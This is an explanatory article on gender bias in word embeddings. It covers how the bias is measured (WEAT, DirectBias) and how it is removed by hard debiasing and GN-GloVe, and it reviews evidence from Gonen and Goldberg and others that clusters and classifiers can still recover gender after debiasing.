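# Debiasing that hides bias: word embeddings, concept erasure and what they imply for alignment tuning

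## Word embeddings and how bias in them is measured

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word. An algorithm learns the numbers from large amounts of text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. Embeddings became a standard part of language software after 2013. They also reproduce gender stereotypes in the text they are learned from. In embeddings learned from Google News articles, for example, "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". From 2016 researchers tried to remove such bias by editing the numbers, but in 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of it could still be recovered. This work has since become a precedent in a dispute over whether training large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to give unprejudiced answers removes a prejudice or only hides it.

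### From text to vectors

Word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists formulated in the 1950s and which holds that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with counts from Wikipedia. Near "cherry", the word "pie" appears 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. For "digital", the same three counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670, and for "information" they are 5, 3,982 and 3,325. Each word's counts form a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number.

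The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v·w) / (|v| |w|)

Here v·w is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and |v| is the length of v. Frequent words have larger counts and so longer vectors, which would look similar to everything if we didn't divide by the lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. On the Wikipedia counts, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". Sorting the vocabulary by cosine with a chosen word gives that word's nearest neighbours. For "frog", the project page of Stanford NLP's *GloVe* lists "frogs", "toad", "lizard" and several Latin names of frog groups.

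Vectors of raw counts are unwieldy because they have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. Google's word2vec program learns short vectors instead. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced its best-known variant, skip-gram, which learns vectors by predicting a word's neighbours. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) reduced the computation needed for training with a shortcut called negative sampling.

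It works like this. Every word starts with two random vectors, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour. The program reads through the text, and when it meets "jam" near "apricot" it shifts the two words' vectors so that their dot product rises. It also draws a handful of random words, say "matrix" and "Tolstoy", and shifts those away from "apricot". For a target vector w, a true neighbour c and random words n₁ to nₖ, each step nudges the vectors so as to increase

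log σ(c·w) + log σ(−n₁·w) + … + log σ(−nₖ·w)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Nobody labels anything by hand. Words that keep the same company receive the same pushes and end up in about the same place.

GloVe, the other method that recurs in the debiasing literature, starts from a complete table of how often words occur together. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, observed that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities show meaning most clearly. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is only 0.085 times as likely, while the ratios for "water" and "fashion" are close to 1. They therefore fitted vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, approximates the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. The logarithm of a ratio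 is a difference of logarithms, so the ratios correspond to differences between word vectors.

Those differences are meaningful in word2vec as well. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Paris". The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the difference between "king" and "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that the same arithmetic on the Google News vectors also produces the pairing in their title. If subtracting "she" from "he" gives a direction that represents gender, researchers can measure how far any word lies along it, and the first attempts at debiasing started from that measurement.

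### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) replaced the anecdotal evidence of striking analogies with a statistical test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when "male" shares a category with "science" than when it shares one with "arts" associates men with science, whatever they say when asked. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

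The test takes two target lists of equal length, X and Y, and measures how close their words lie to those in two attribute lists, A and B. In the career and family test, X holds eight male first names (John, Paul, Mike and so on) and Y eight female ones (Amy, Joan, Lisa). A holds eight career words such as "salary" and "executive", and B eight family words such as "wedding" and "parents". Each target word w gets a score:

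s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the name lies closer to the career words than to the family words. The effect size d compares the two sets of names:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Because the denominator includes the gap between the two sets, d cannot exceed 2.

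A permutation test then measures how easily chance could produce the result. The test statistic is the sum of the scores over X minus the sum over Y. If the gender of the names made no difference, the actual split into male and female names would be no more likely to give a large statistic than any other split of the sixteen names into two groups of eight. There are 12,870 such splits, and the p-value is the share of them that give a larger statistic than the actual split.

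Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text and repeated it on the Google News vectors. The three gender tests gave the following results.

| Association tested | GloVe: d (p, rounded up) | word2vec: d (p, rounded up) |
|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 (0.001) | 1.89 (0.0001) |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female words | 1.06 (0.018) | 0.97 (0.027) |
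| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.24 (0.01) | 1.24 (0.01) |

Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large, but the paper warns that WEAT effect sizes are only loosely comparable to those from human studies. The "subjects" in a WEAT are words, and their vectors combine the writing of enormous numbers of people. A WEAT score therefore describes a body of text as represented by one algorithm, not any person's attitude.

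For 50 occupations, the same paper also compared each word's association with female terms to the percentage of workers in that job who were women in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. A good part of what one would call bias in an embedding is therefore also an accurate record of who does which job, so an edit that removes the bias will also remove some of that information.

WEAT's effect size, d, is relative, so it can be positive even when female names lie closer to career words than to family words, as long as male names lie closer still. A large d also need not be statistically significant, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. When WEAT is used to judge a repair,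 though, the greater concern is that it may miss remaining bias. A score near zero shows only that these particular word lists no longer differ in their average cosines, and it doesn't measure bias in the rest of the space.

### Why the associations mattered

Gender bias in word embeddings matters mainly because other systems use the embeddings. Mikolov and colleagues expected their vectors to improve machine translation, information retrieval and question answering, and by 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues could cite research that used embeddings to rank web pages and parse CVs. They gave a hypothetical example in which someone searches for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory holds 127 student pages that are identical except for the names. Because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, a search engine that relied on them would rank the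 page of a student named John above that of a student named Mary.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) recorded concern that automatic résumé filters would prefer men when applicants differed only in gender. In translation, Caliskan and colleagues reported an observed example: Google Translate rendered two Turkish sentences, both using a pronoun that can mean "he" or "she", as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". This is evidence of bias in a finished product, but it does not trace the bias to any particular set of word vectors. In 2016, researchers had only assumptions about how much an embedding's geometry contributes to the behaviour of a system built on it, and they tested those assumptions later.

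### Projection, clustering and classifiers

The simplest way to take something out of a vector is orthogonal projection. Let g be a vector of length 1 that points in the unwanted direction. The dot product x·g measures how far x extends along g, and subtracting exactly that much gives

x′ = x − (x·g)g

Suppose g = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (2, 1, 3). Then x·g = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and x′ = x − (x·g)g = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The new vector has no component along g, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and its third coordinate is unchanged. In a 300-dimensional embedding, the operation removes the component along g and leaves the 299 dimensions orthogonal to it unchanged, so two words keep whatever they shared in those dimensions.

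Researchers can check what bias remains by grouping the word vectors with the k-means algorithm, which uses no gender labels. It places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. With k = 2 and equal numbers of stereotypically male and female words, clusters unrelated to gender would match the stereotypes for about half the words. A much better match means that the vectors are still grouped by gender.

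A classifier learns from labelled examples. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and chooses a class by whether the total exceeds a threshold, so its boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. It can't separate some patterns. For example, suppose the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are in one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are in another. No straight line gets more than three of the four right, and the two classes have the same average, (0, 0). A simple nonlinear rule does separate them, because the product of the two coordinates is positive in the first class and negative in the second.

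Nonlinear classifiers can learn rules of this sort. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Its kernel version compares a new point with the training examples using a nonlinear similarity function, which lets the boundary curve. A small neural network can also learn a curved boundary, by passing the vector through one or more intermediate layers. This matters because the exact erasure methods of 2022 and 2023 guarantee protection only against linear predictors.

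### Probes

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from another model's vectors while that model stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to 2015 work on word embeddings. Most of the article is about how easily people misread the results.

A probe's high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the vectors. Hewitt and Liang tested for this in 2019 by giving words random labels, which a probe can only memorise. Linear probes did much worse on the random labels than on the real ones, while nonlinear probes often did well on both. That is a reason to prefer simple probes, but Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most powerful probe available because it gives the best estimate of the information present. There is good reason to use a powerful probe when checking whether an edit has removed gender, since a weak one may miss information that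 remains. The check also needs random-label controls and test words that were not in the probe's training data.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still predict the property from the models' vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, accordingly treats a probe's success as correlational evidence, which is weaker than causal evidence about how the model computes its output. A probe tests only the first of three separate claims: that gender is recoverable from a set of vectors, that a system uses it, and that a system has an attitude, meaning a disposition to favour or disfavour women or men.

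Word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, so "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the device share one. Language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, depending on the text around it. Researchers can still take cosines of these vectors, project them, cluster them and train probes on them, but they must now choose which sentences to feed in and which layer to read. Sun and colleagues describe an early adaptation, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, which applies WEAT to vectors for whole sentences. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* put WEAT's words into templates such as "T likes A", with a target word for T and an attribute for A, and scored the association from the model's probabilities instead of from cosines.

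## 2016 to 2018: deleting the gender direction

Sun and colleagues trace the first attempt to delete gender from word vectors to *Rejecting the gender binary*, a blog post by a historian (Schmidt, 2015). Schmidt trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers, then projected every word vector twice, to remove the difference between "he" and "she" and the difference between "man" and "woman". This moved "guy" from the 1,826th nearest word to "she" to about the sixth. Schmidt wanted to study language, and the edited vectors helped to find pairs of words that students use in the same way, one for men and the other for women, such as "genius" and "goddess" or "cool" and "sweet".

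Projecting the gender direction out of every word also removes gender from "mother" and "king", where it is part of the meaning. Working independently, Bolukbasi and colleagues kept gender in such words and removed it from the rest of the vocabulary. Their procedure became known as hard debiasing, and most later researchers start from it or dispute it.

### Finding the direction

A single pair of words gives an unreliable gender direction. "Man" is also a verb ("man the station") and an exclamation, and "grandfather" can mean to exempt someone from a new regulation, so the differences between male and female words are not parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

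They first checked the pairs against people's judgements. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, suggested words that are male or female by definition ("menswear", "waitress") or by stereotype ("football", "sewing"). For each pair, the researchers guessed each word's gender from which member of the pair lay closer to it. Using she–he, they guessed correctly for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones, and every pair gave at least 75% accuracy on both lists.

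They combined the ten differences using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for most of the variation, far more than it does for ten random vectors. They took this component, scaled to length 1, as the gender direction g.

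The direct bias of an embedding is then the average size of the supposedly neutral words' components along g:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The sum runs over the set N of neutral words, and |N| is the number of words in that set. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 0, any overlap with g counts as full bias, which might suit a college admissions system, where even a slight preference is unacceptable. With c = 1, a word counts in proportion to its overlap.

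For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, DirectBias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. The value is well above chance, since a random direction in 300 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with g. But for a word with a cosine of 0.08, the gender component makes up only 0.08², or 0.64%, of the vector's squared length, so deleting it leaves nearly all of the vector in place.

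The component corresponds to gender stereotypes that people recognise. Ten workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between "she" and "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male extreme.

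### Neutralize and Equalize

Hard debiasing needs a list of words that should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "husband", went through the results by hand and kept 218 gender-specific words out of a vocabulary of 26,377. They treated doubtful cases as neutral. For example, they classed "vest" as neutral because people of any gender can wear one, although its dictionary definition mentions men. They then trained a linear support vector machine on the 218 words to cover all 3 million entries in the Google News vectors, which extended the list to 6,449 words.

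The first step, Neutralize, deletes every neutral word's component along g by orthogonal projection and rescales the result to length 1. This alone does not make "babysit" equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words also differ in ways that g does not capture. The second step, Equalize, removes the other differences. For each gendered pair it averages the two vectors and deletes the average's component along g, which leaves a shared part ν. It then rebuilds both words as

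e′ = ν ± √(1 − |ν|²) g

with a plus for one and a minus for the other. The square root makes the new vectors' length exactly 1.

For example, in three dimensions, let g be the first axis, and let "grandmother" be (0.64, 0.6, 0.48), "grandfather" (−0.64, 0.6, −0.48) and "babysit", already neutralized, (0, 0.6, 0.8). The dot product of "babysit" with "grandmother" is 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744, and with "grandfather" it is 0.36 − 0.384 = −0.024. The whole gap comes from the third axis, which is orthogonal to g. Equalize computes ν = (0, 0.6, 0) and moves "grandmother" to (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "grandfather" to (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which makes both dot products 0.36.

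The same holds for every neutral word w and every equalized pair e₁ and e₂, because e₁ − e₂ lies entirely along g and w has no component along g. Therefore w·(e₁ − e₂) = 0, and the two dot products are equal. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2(w·e), so the distances are equal too. "Babysit" can still be closer to "grandmother" and "grandfather" than to "guy" and "gal". The guarantee also doesn't cover the distance between two neutral words.

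Equalize also destroys distinctions that some programs need. A language model should find "to grandfather a regulation" likelier than "to grandmother a regulation", and after equalizing it loses part of the basis for that. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a milder alternative, soft debiasing. It looks for one linear map T, applied to all the vectors, that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

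where the columns of W are all the word vectors, those of N the neutral ones, and B is the gender direction. The first term penalises any change in the dot products between words, and the second penalises whatever gender component the neutral words retain. A very large λ removes that component completely, as Neutralize does. With the λ of 0.2 that they chose, soft debiasing removed less of the bias than hard debiasing did, and later work mostly took up the hard version.

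### The crowd test and the benchmarks

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the result by generating analogies. Their program searched for pairs of words that are fairly similar in meaning and whose vector difference points in nearly the same direction as "she" minus "he". Ten workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. A majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs from the original vectors, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and in 6% of the pairs generated after hard debiasing. The number of appropriate analogies, such as queen–king, stayed about the same.

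The algebra made most of the drop inevitable. After Equalize, "she" minus "he" lies along g, and after Neutralize the difference between any two neutral words is at right angles to g. A pair such as nurse–surgeon therefore scores exactly zero and cannot reach the top 150, however much of the stereotype the two vectors retain. The pairs in which workers still saw a stereotype, such as hostess–bartender and ballerina–dancer, all contain a word from the gender-specific list, which the method deliberately leaves gendered. The test shows that the edit worked as designed and that people notice the difference in the analogies, but it could not detect stereotypes that the vectors encode in other ways.

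The edit barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. On two collections of human similarity ratings, the score went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and on an analogy benchmark it stayed at 57.0. Bolukbasi and colleagues presented this as evidence that debiasing preserves what makes embeddings useful. The stable scores also follow from how little the edit removes. These benchmarks mostly measure how similar ordinary words are to each other, and an edit that barely changes those similarities also leaves any stereotypes in them nearly intact.

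None of this tested a finished language system. Referees for NIPS 2016, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, had noticed this gap in an earlier draft. One asked how the debiased vectors would perform on standard tasks such as recognising names in text. Another noted the lack of a "higher level natural language experiment" and wondered whether a linear transformation could handle more complex stereotypes.

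### Indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that deleting the gender direction might not be enough. They wrote that even if someone removed "he", "she" and every other gendered word from an embedding, "receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football". They used the term "indirect bias" for similarity between neutral words that comes from a shared gender association.

The difficulty is to separate it from legitimate similarity. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be close anyway because of what mathematicians do. To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, the paper splits each vector into its component along g and the remainder w⊥, and compares the similarity before and after deleting the component:

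β(w, v) = (w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (|w⊥| |v⊥|)) / (w·v)

A β of 0 means that deleting the gender component leaves the similarity between two words unchanged, and a β of 1 means that the similarity disappears. β was 0.67 for "softball" and "receptionist", 0.35 for "softball" and "waitress", and −0.01 for "softball" and "pitcher", which are related because pitcher is a position in softball.

Because β is a share of the original similarity, it can be high even when two words are only weakly associated. For example, if two words have gender components of 0.3 and 0.2, β is 57% when their cosine is 0.1 but only 6% when it is 0.5. The 67% for "receptionist" therefore means that gender explains most of the similarity between the two words, but that similarity may be weak.

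β also cannot measure how well hard debiasing worked. The formula treats gender as only the component along g, which Neutralize deletes from every neutral word. β is therefore automatically 0 for every pair of neutral words, even if the stereotype also affected other parts of their vectors.

To examine indirect bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations by how far they lay towards "softball" on the line from "football" to "softball". Before debiasing, the top five were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". Afterwards they were "pitcher", "infielder", "major leaguer", "bookkeeper" and "investigator". This is a clear improvement, although "bookkeeper", one of the dozen most female occupations on the paper's own list, only moved from second place to fourth. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that hard debiasing significantly reduces both direct and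 indirect bias. Their evidence for indirect bias is this one pair of sports, and they say that the effect is hard to quantify without a "ground truth". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) objected that Bolukbasi and colleagues had treated indirect bias mostly as a nuance and had not measured its extent before and after debiasing.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) raised a related objection within weeks of the paper's release. Their August draft of the study that introduced WEAT, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, called debiasing "fairness through blindness". They argued that debiasing changes what a system perceives but not how it acts on its perceptions, so prejudice can return through proxies, features that correlate with gender without naming it. They acknowledged that Bolukbasi and colleagues had considered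 indirect bias, but they also thought that editing the vectors must reduce accuracy somewhat, since the associations are partly a true record of who does which job. They preferred to leave the knowledge in place and build systems that can follow an explicit rule against acting on it, as people can.

Schmidt (2016), in the post *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, disagreed with part of this. Schmidt described the new algorithm as similar to the 2015 one but better, and said it assumes that anyone who can name a prejudice can "make it disappear through linear algebra". Schmidt still thought inaction was more dangerous, because a job recommendation engine obviously needs debiasing, and telling engineers to consult ethicists before they touch an embedding would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. Some developers had already chosen debiasing by 2017, when ConceptNet, an open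 database of common-sense knowledge, adopted word vectors with it built in.

### GN-GloVe

Hard debiasing edits word vectors after training. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) changed the training itself, for two reasons. Hard debiasing relies on a classifier to decide which words are neutral, and the classifier's mistakes carry over into the vectors. It also removes gender information that is essential in fields such as medicine. The paper's method, GN-GloVe, collects gender information in the last coordinate of each vector, which users can keep or drop.

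GloVe learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the vectors fit the co-occurrence counts. GN-GloVe adds two terms:

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe loss. J_D is minus the distance between two sums of the last coordinate, one over words that are male by definition and the other over words that are female by definition. Minimising J_D pushes "waiter" and "waitress" towards opposite ends of that coordinate. Training keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1, so they can't move apart without limit.

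J_E involves the remaining coordinates, a, of the neutral words:

J_E = Σ (v·a)²

Here v is a gender direction, the average difference between the male and female members of a list of word pairs. The program re-estimates v at the start of each pass through the data. The term penalises any component of a neutral word's vector along v. Apart from scaling, it is DirectBias with c = 2, so GN-GloVe penalises nearly the same quantity that hard debiasing deletes.

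Zhao and colleagues trained GloVe and GN-GloVe on the 2017 English Wikipedia and made a third set of vectors by applying hard debiasing to GloVe. They measured bias as the average projection of occupation words onto the difference between "he" and "she". The average was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe (35% lower) and 0.019 for hard-debiased GloVe.

GN-GloVe did better at telling definitions from stereotypes. In the SemBias test, a program chooses which of four word pairs best matches he–she: a definitional pair such as waiter–waitress, a stereotypical one such as doctor–nurse, or one of two unrelated pairs such as dog–cat. GN-GloVe picked the definitional pair in 97.7% of 440 questions, against 84.1% for hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2% for GloVe. But 20 of the 22 definitional pairs had been used as seed words in GN-GloVe's training, which deliberately pushed the two words in each pair apart.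 On the 40 questions built from the other two pairs, GN-GloVe's score fell to 75%, and it picked the stereotypical pair 15% of the time, compared with 1.4% on the full set. It still beat GloVe (57.5%) and hard-debiased GloVe (25%) on those 40 questions, though that is a very small sample.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the kind of test the NIPS referees had found missing, one in a working language system. They tested coreference resolution, the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. The WinoBias dataset contains sentences such as "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", where "he" is the CEO, and copies with the pronoun's gender swapped. A system that ignored stereotypes would do equally well on both versions. The researchers trained the same coreference system with each set of vectors and compared its F1 scores, which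 measure accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Vectors | Pronoun fits the stereotype | Pronoun goes against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

On ordinary text, the four versions scored within 0.6 points of each other. Changing only the vectors cut the gap by about half, which is good evidence that the system had been using gender information in them. Even in the best cases, a gap of 15 to 16 points remained. The experiment can't show whether this came from bias left in the vectors or from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts that the system also learned from. According to Sun and colleagues, those texts mention one gender far more often than the other.

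### The shared measure

Gonen and Goldberg observed that both methods substantially reduce bias when it is defined as a word's projection on the gender direction. The main evidence that the methods worked also relied on this projection. Hard debiasing sets the projection to zero for neutral words, and the analogy test and β both depend on it. GN-GloVe penalises the projection during training, and the 35% drop is in nearly the same quantity.

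An embedding can score low on DirectBias and still contain a great deal of bias. For example, all the stereotypically female occupations could form one tight cluster and all the stereotypically male ones another, with the line between the two clusters at right angles to g. DirectBias could then be zero, and every occupation could be equally far from "he" and "she", but anyone who knew where "nurse" and "receptionist" lay could still guess that "librarian" belonged with them. Of the bias tests in the two papers, only the coreference experiment could have detected this pattern, and it couldn't have separated the pattern's effect from that of the training texts. Gonen and Goldberg looked for such clusters in the debiased vectors that both teams had released, and found them.

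## 2019: gender recovered from debiased embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg presented their results at the NAACL conference in June 2019. Using the vectors that the two teams had released, they compared the hard-debiased Google News vectors with the originals, and GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries and removed any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation, any longer than 20 characters, and the words that each method treats as gendered, such as "mother" and "queen". This left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

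They then computed each word's original bias, its projection onto the difference between "he" and "she" in the vectors before debiasing. Four of their five experiments test how well the debiased vectors still predict this original bias, and the fifth is a Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

### Clusters, neighbours and occupations

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest original male bias and the 500 with the strongest original female bias. In the Google News vectors, the female list starts with "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy", and the male list with "rookie", "burly", "hero", "training camp" and "journeyman". They then ran k-means with two clusters on the words' debiased vectors. After hard debiasing, 925 of the 1,000 words landed in the cluster that matched their original bias, compared with about 500 expected by chance.

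| Test | Google News, before → after hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching original bias, 1,000 words | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Correlation of original bias with bias by neighbours | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| The same correlation for occupations | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |
| SVM accuracy on 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

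After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which people also associate with women. Because of this clustering, Gonen and Goldberg measured a word's bias as the share of its k nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased or female-biased. They correlated this share with the word's own original bias, first for words in general and then for the occupations that both debiasing teams had used. A correlation of 1 would mean that the neighbours predict the original bias perfectly, and 0 that they don't help predict it.

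The correlation was already well below 1 before debiasing, and that earlier value is the fair baseline. GN-GloVe barely changed it. Hard debiasing lowered it noticeably for occupations, where the squared correlation (the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for) fell from 56% to 37%. The direct bias of the same words suggests a much larger reduction, since hard debiasing sets it to exactly zero.

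Other researchers have found similar results. In *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021), Dawkins applied hard debiasing to GloVe vectors and clustered the 1,500 most biased words. The clusters matched the original bias for 79.0% of the words, and for 85.3% with GN-GloVe after its gender coordinate was dropped. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports accuracies of 99.9% and 100% for two sets of Dutch vectors, both before and after hard debiasing. A third Dutch set, made with FastText (a successor to word2vec that also uses the letters inside a word), scored 61.1% before debiasing and 60.5% after. K-means had grouped those words by something other than gender bias even before debiasing, so the test could not have shown whether debiasing worked. A high clustering score is therefore strong evidence that an embedding still encodes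 gender, but a low one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Names instead of pronouns

The standard WEAT for careers and family uses first names, but the tests for mathematics and science use gendered words such as "he" and "sister". Both debiasing methods handle such words explicitly, so Gonen and Goldberg replaced them with the sixteen first names from the career test. After hard debiasing, the p-values were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts. For GN-GloVe they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064. The words can be split in 12,870 ways, so a p-value of 0 means that no other split gave a stronger association than the stereotypical one, 0.00016 means that two did, and 0.0467 means that about 600 did.

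Hard debiasing makes "salary" equally close to both words of a pair only if the pair is on its list to equalize, and the names in the test aren't on that list. "John" and "Amy" still differ in the other 299 dimensions, where "salary" can be closer to "John".

The paper gives no effect sizes and no values from before debiasing, so its p-values show that an association remains but not how much it shrank. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) reported both a few months later in *It's All in the Name*, using word2vec vectors they had trained on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing lowered the effect size for careers and family from 1.88 to 1.81, where the maximum is 2.

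WEAT is still the least reliable of the five tests. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) showed that it can report bias where there is none if the male and female words are not equally common. More frequent words have longer vectors, so if a word has the same dot product with a male and a female word, it will have a smaller cosine with the more frequent one. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" occur about equally often in most texts, but two lists of names may not. The paper also found that, according to WEAT, "door" is more male than "curtain" when the gender words are "masculine" and "feminine", and more female when they are "man" and "woman", with the maximum effect size both times.

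### A classifier trained on 1,000 words

The last experiment tests whether a program that has learned the gender of some words can work out the gender of others. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 most biased words, half of them male and half female, and trained a support vector machine on a random 1,000. It used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, under which the similarity of two vectors x and y is

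K(x, y) = exp(−γ |x − y|²)

The kernel equals 1 when two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The classifier labels a new word by a weighted vote of the training words, with the closest words counting most, so it does well when words of the same gender lie near each other.

On the other 4,000 words, the classifier was right 88.88% of the time after hard debiasing and 96.53% of the time with GN-GloVe. Hard debiasing raised its errors from 70 to about 445, and GN-GloVe raised them from 54 to about 139. Guessing would produce 2,000 errors. Memorising the training words would not help with words the classifier had never seen, but the task is probably somewhat easier than it looks, because some test words may have been plurals of training words.

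The curved boundary that this kernel allows was unnecessary. On GloVe vectors after hard debiasing, Dawkins got 94.6% with the RBF kernel and 92.5% with a linear classifier. For GN-GloVe the figures were 99.4% and 99.1%. Other directions in the space therefore still separated the words by gender, and researchers could look for those directions and delete them too, which is how INLP, introduced in 2020, works.

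### Why the groups survive

A small example shows how direct bias can vanish while the groups stay in place. Suppose that an embedding has three coordinates, that the difference between "he" and "she" lies along the first, and that four occupations have these vectors:

| Word | Original vector | First coordinate deleted |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−1, −2, 1) | (0, −2, 1) |
| receptionist | (−1, −2, −1) | (0, −2, −1) |
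| captain | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| engineer | (1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, −1) |

Every original vector has length √6, so each word has a cosine of 1/√6 or −1/√6 with the gender direction, and the direct bias is about 0.41. Deleting the first coordinate reduces the direct bias to zero, and "nurse" and "captain" are then each as close to "he" as to "she".

The deletion hardly changes the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist". Their dot product was 1 + 4 − 1 = 4, so their cosine was 4/6, or 0.67. After the deletion, the dot product is 4 − 1 = 3 and both vectors have length √5, so the cosine is 3/5, or 0.60. The cosine between "nurse" and "captain" goes from −0.67 to −0.60. "Nurse" is now 2 away from "receptionist" and 4 away from "captain", so k-means would put the two stereotypically female jobs in one cluster and the two stereotypically male jobs in the other. A classifier could separate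 the two groups using only the sign of the second coordinate.

The same arithmetic applies to real vectors. If two words have cosines a and b with the gender direction and a cosine of c with each other, then after deletion their cosine is

c′ = (c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

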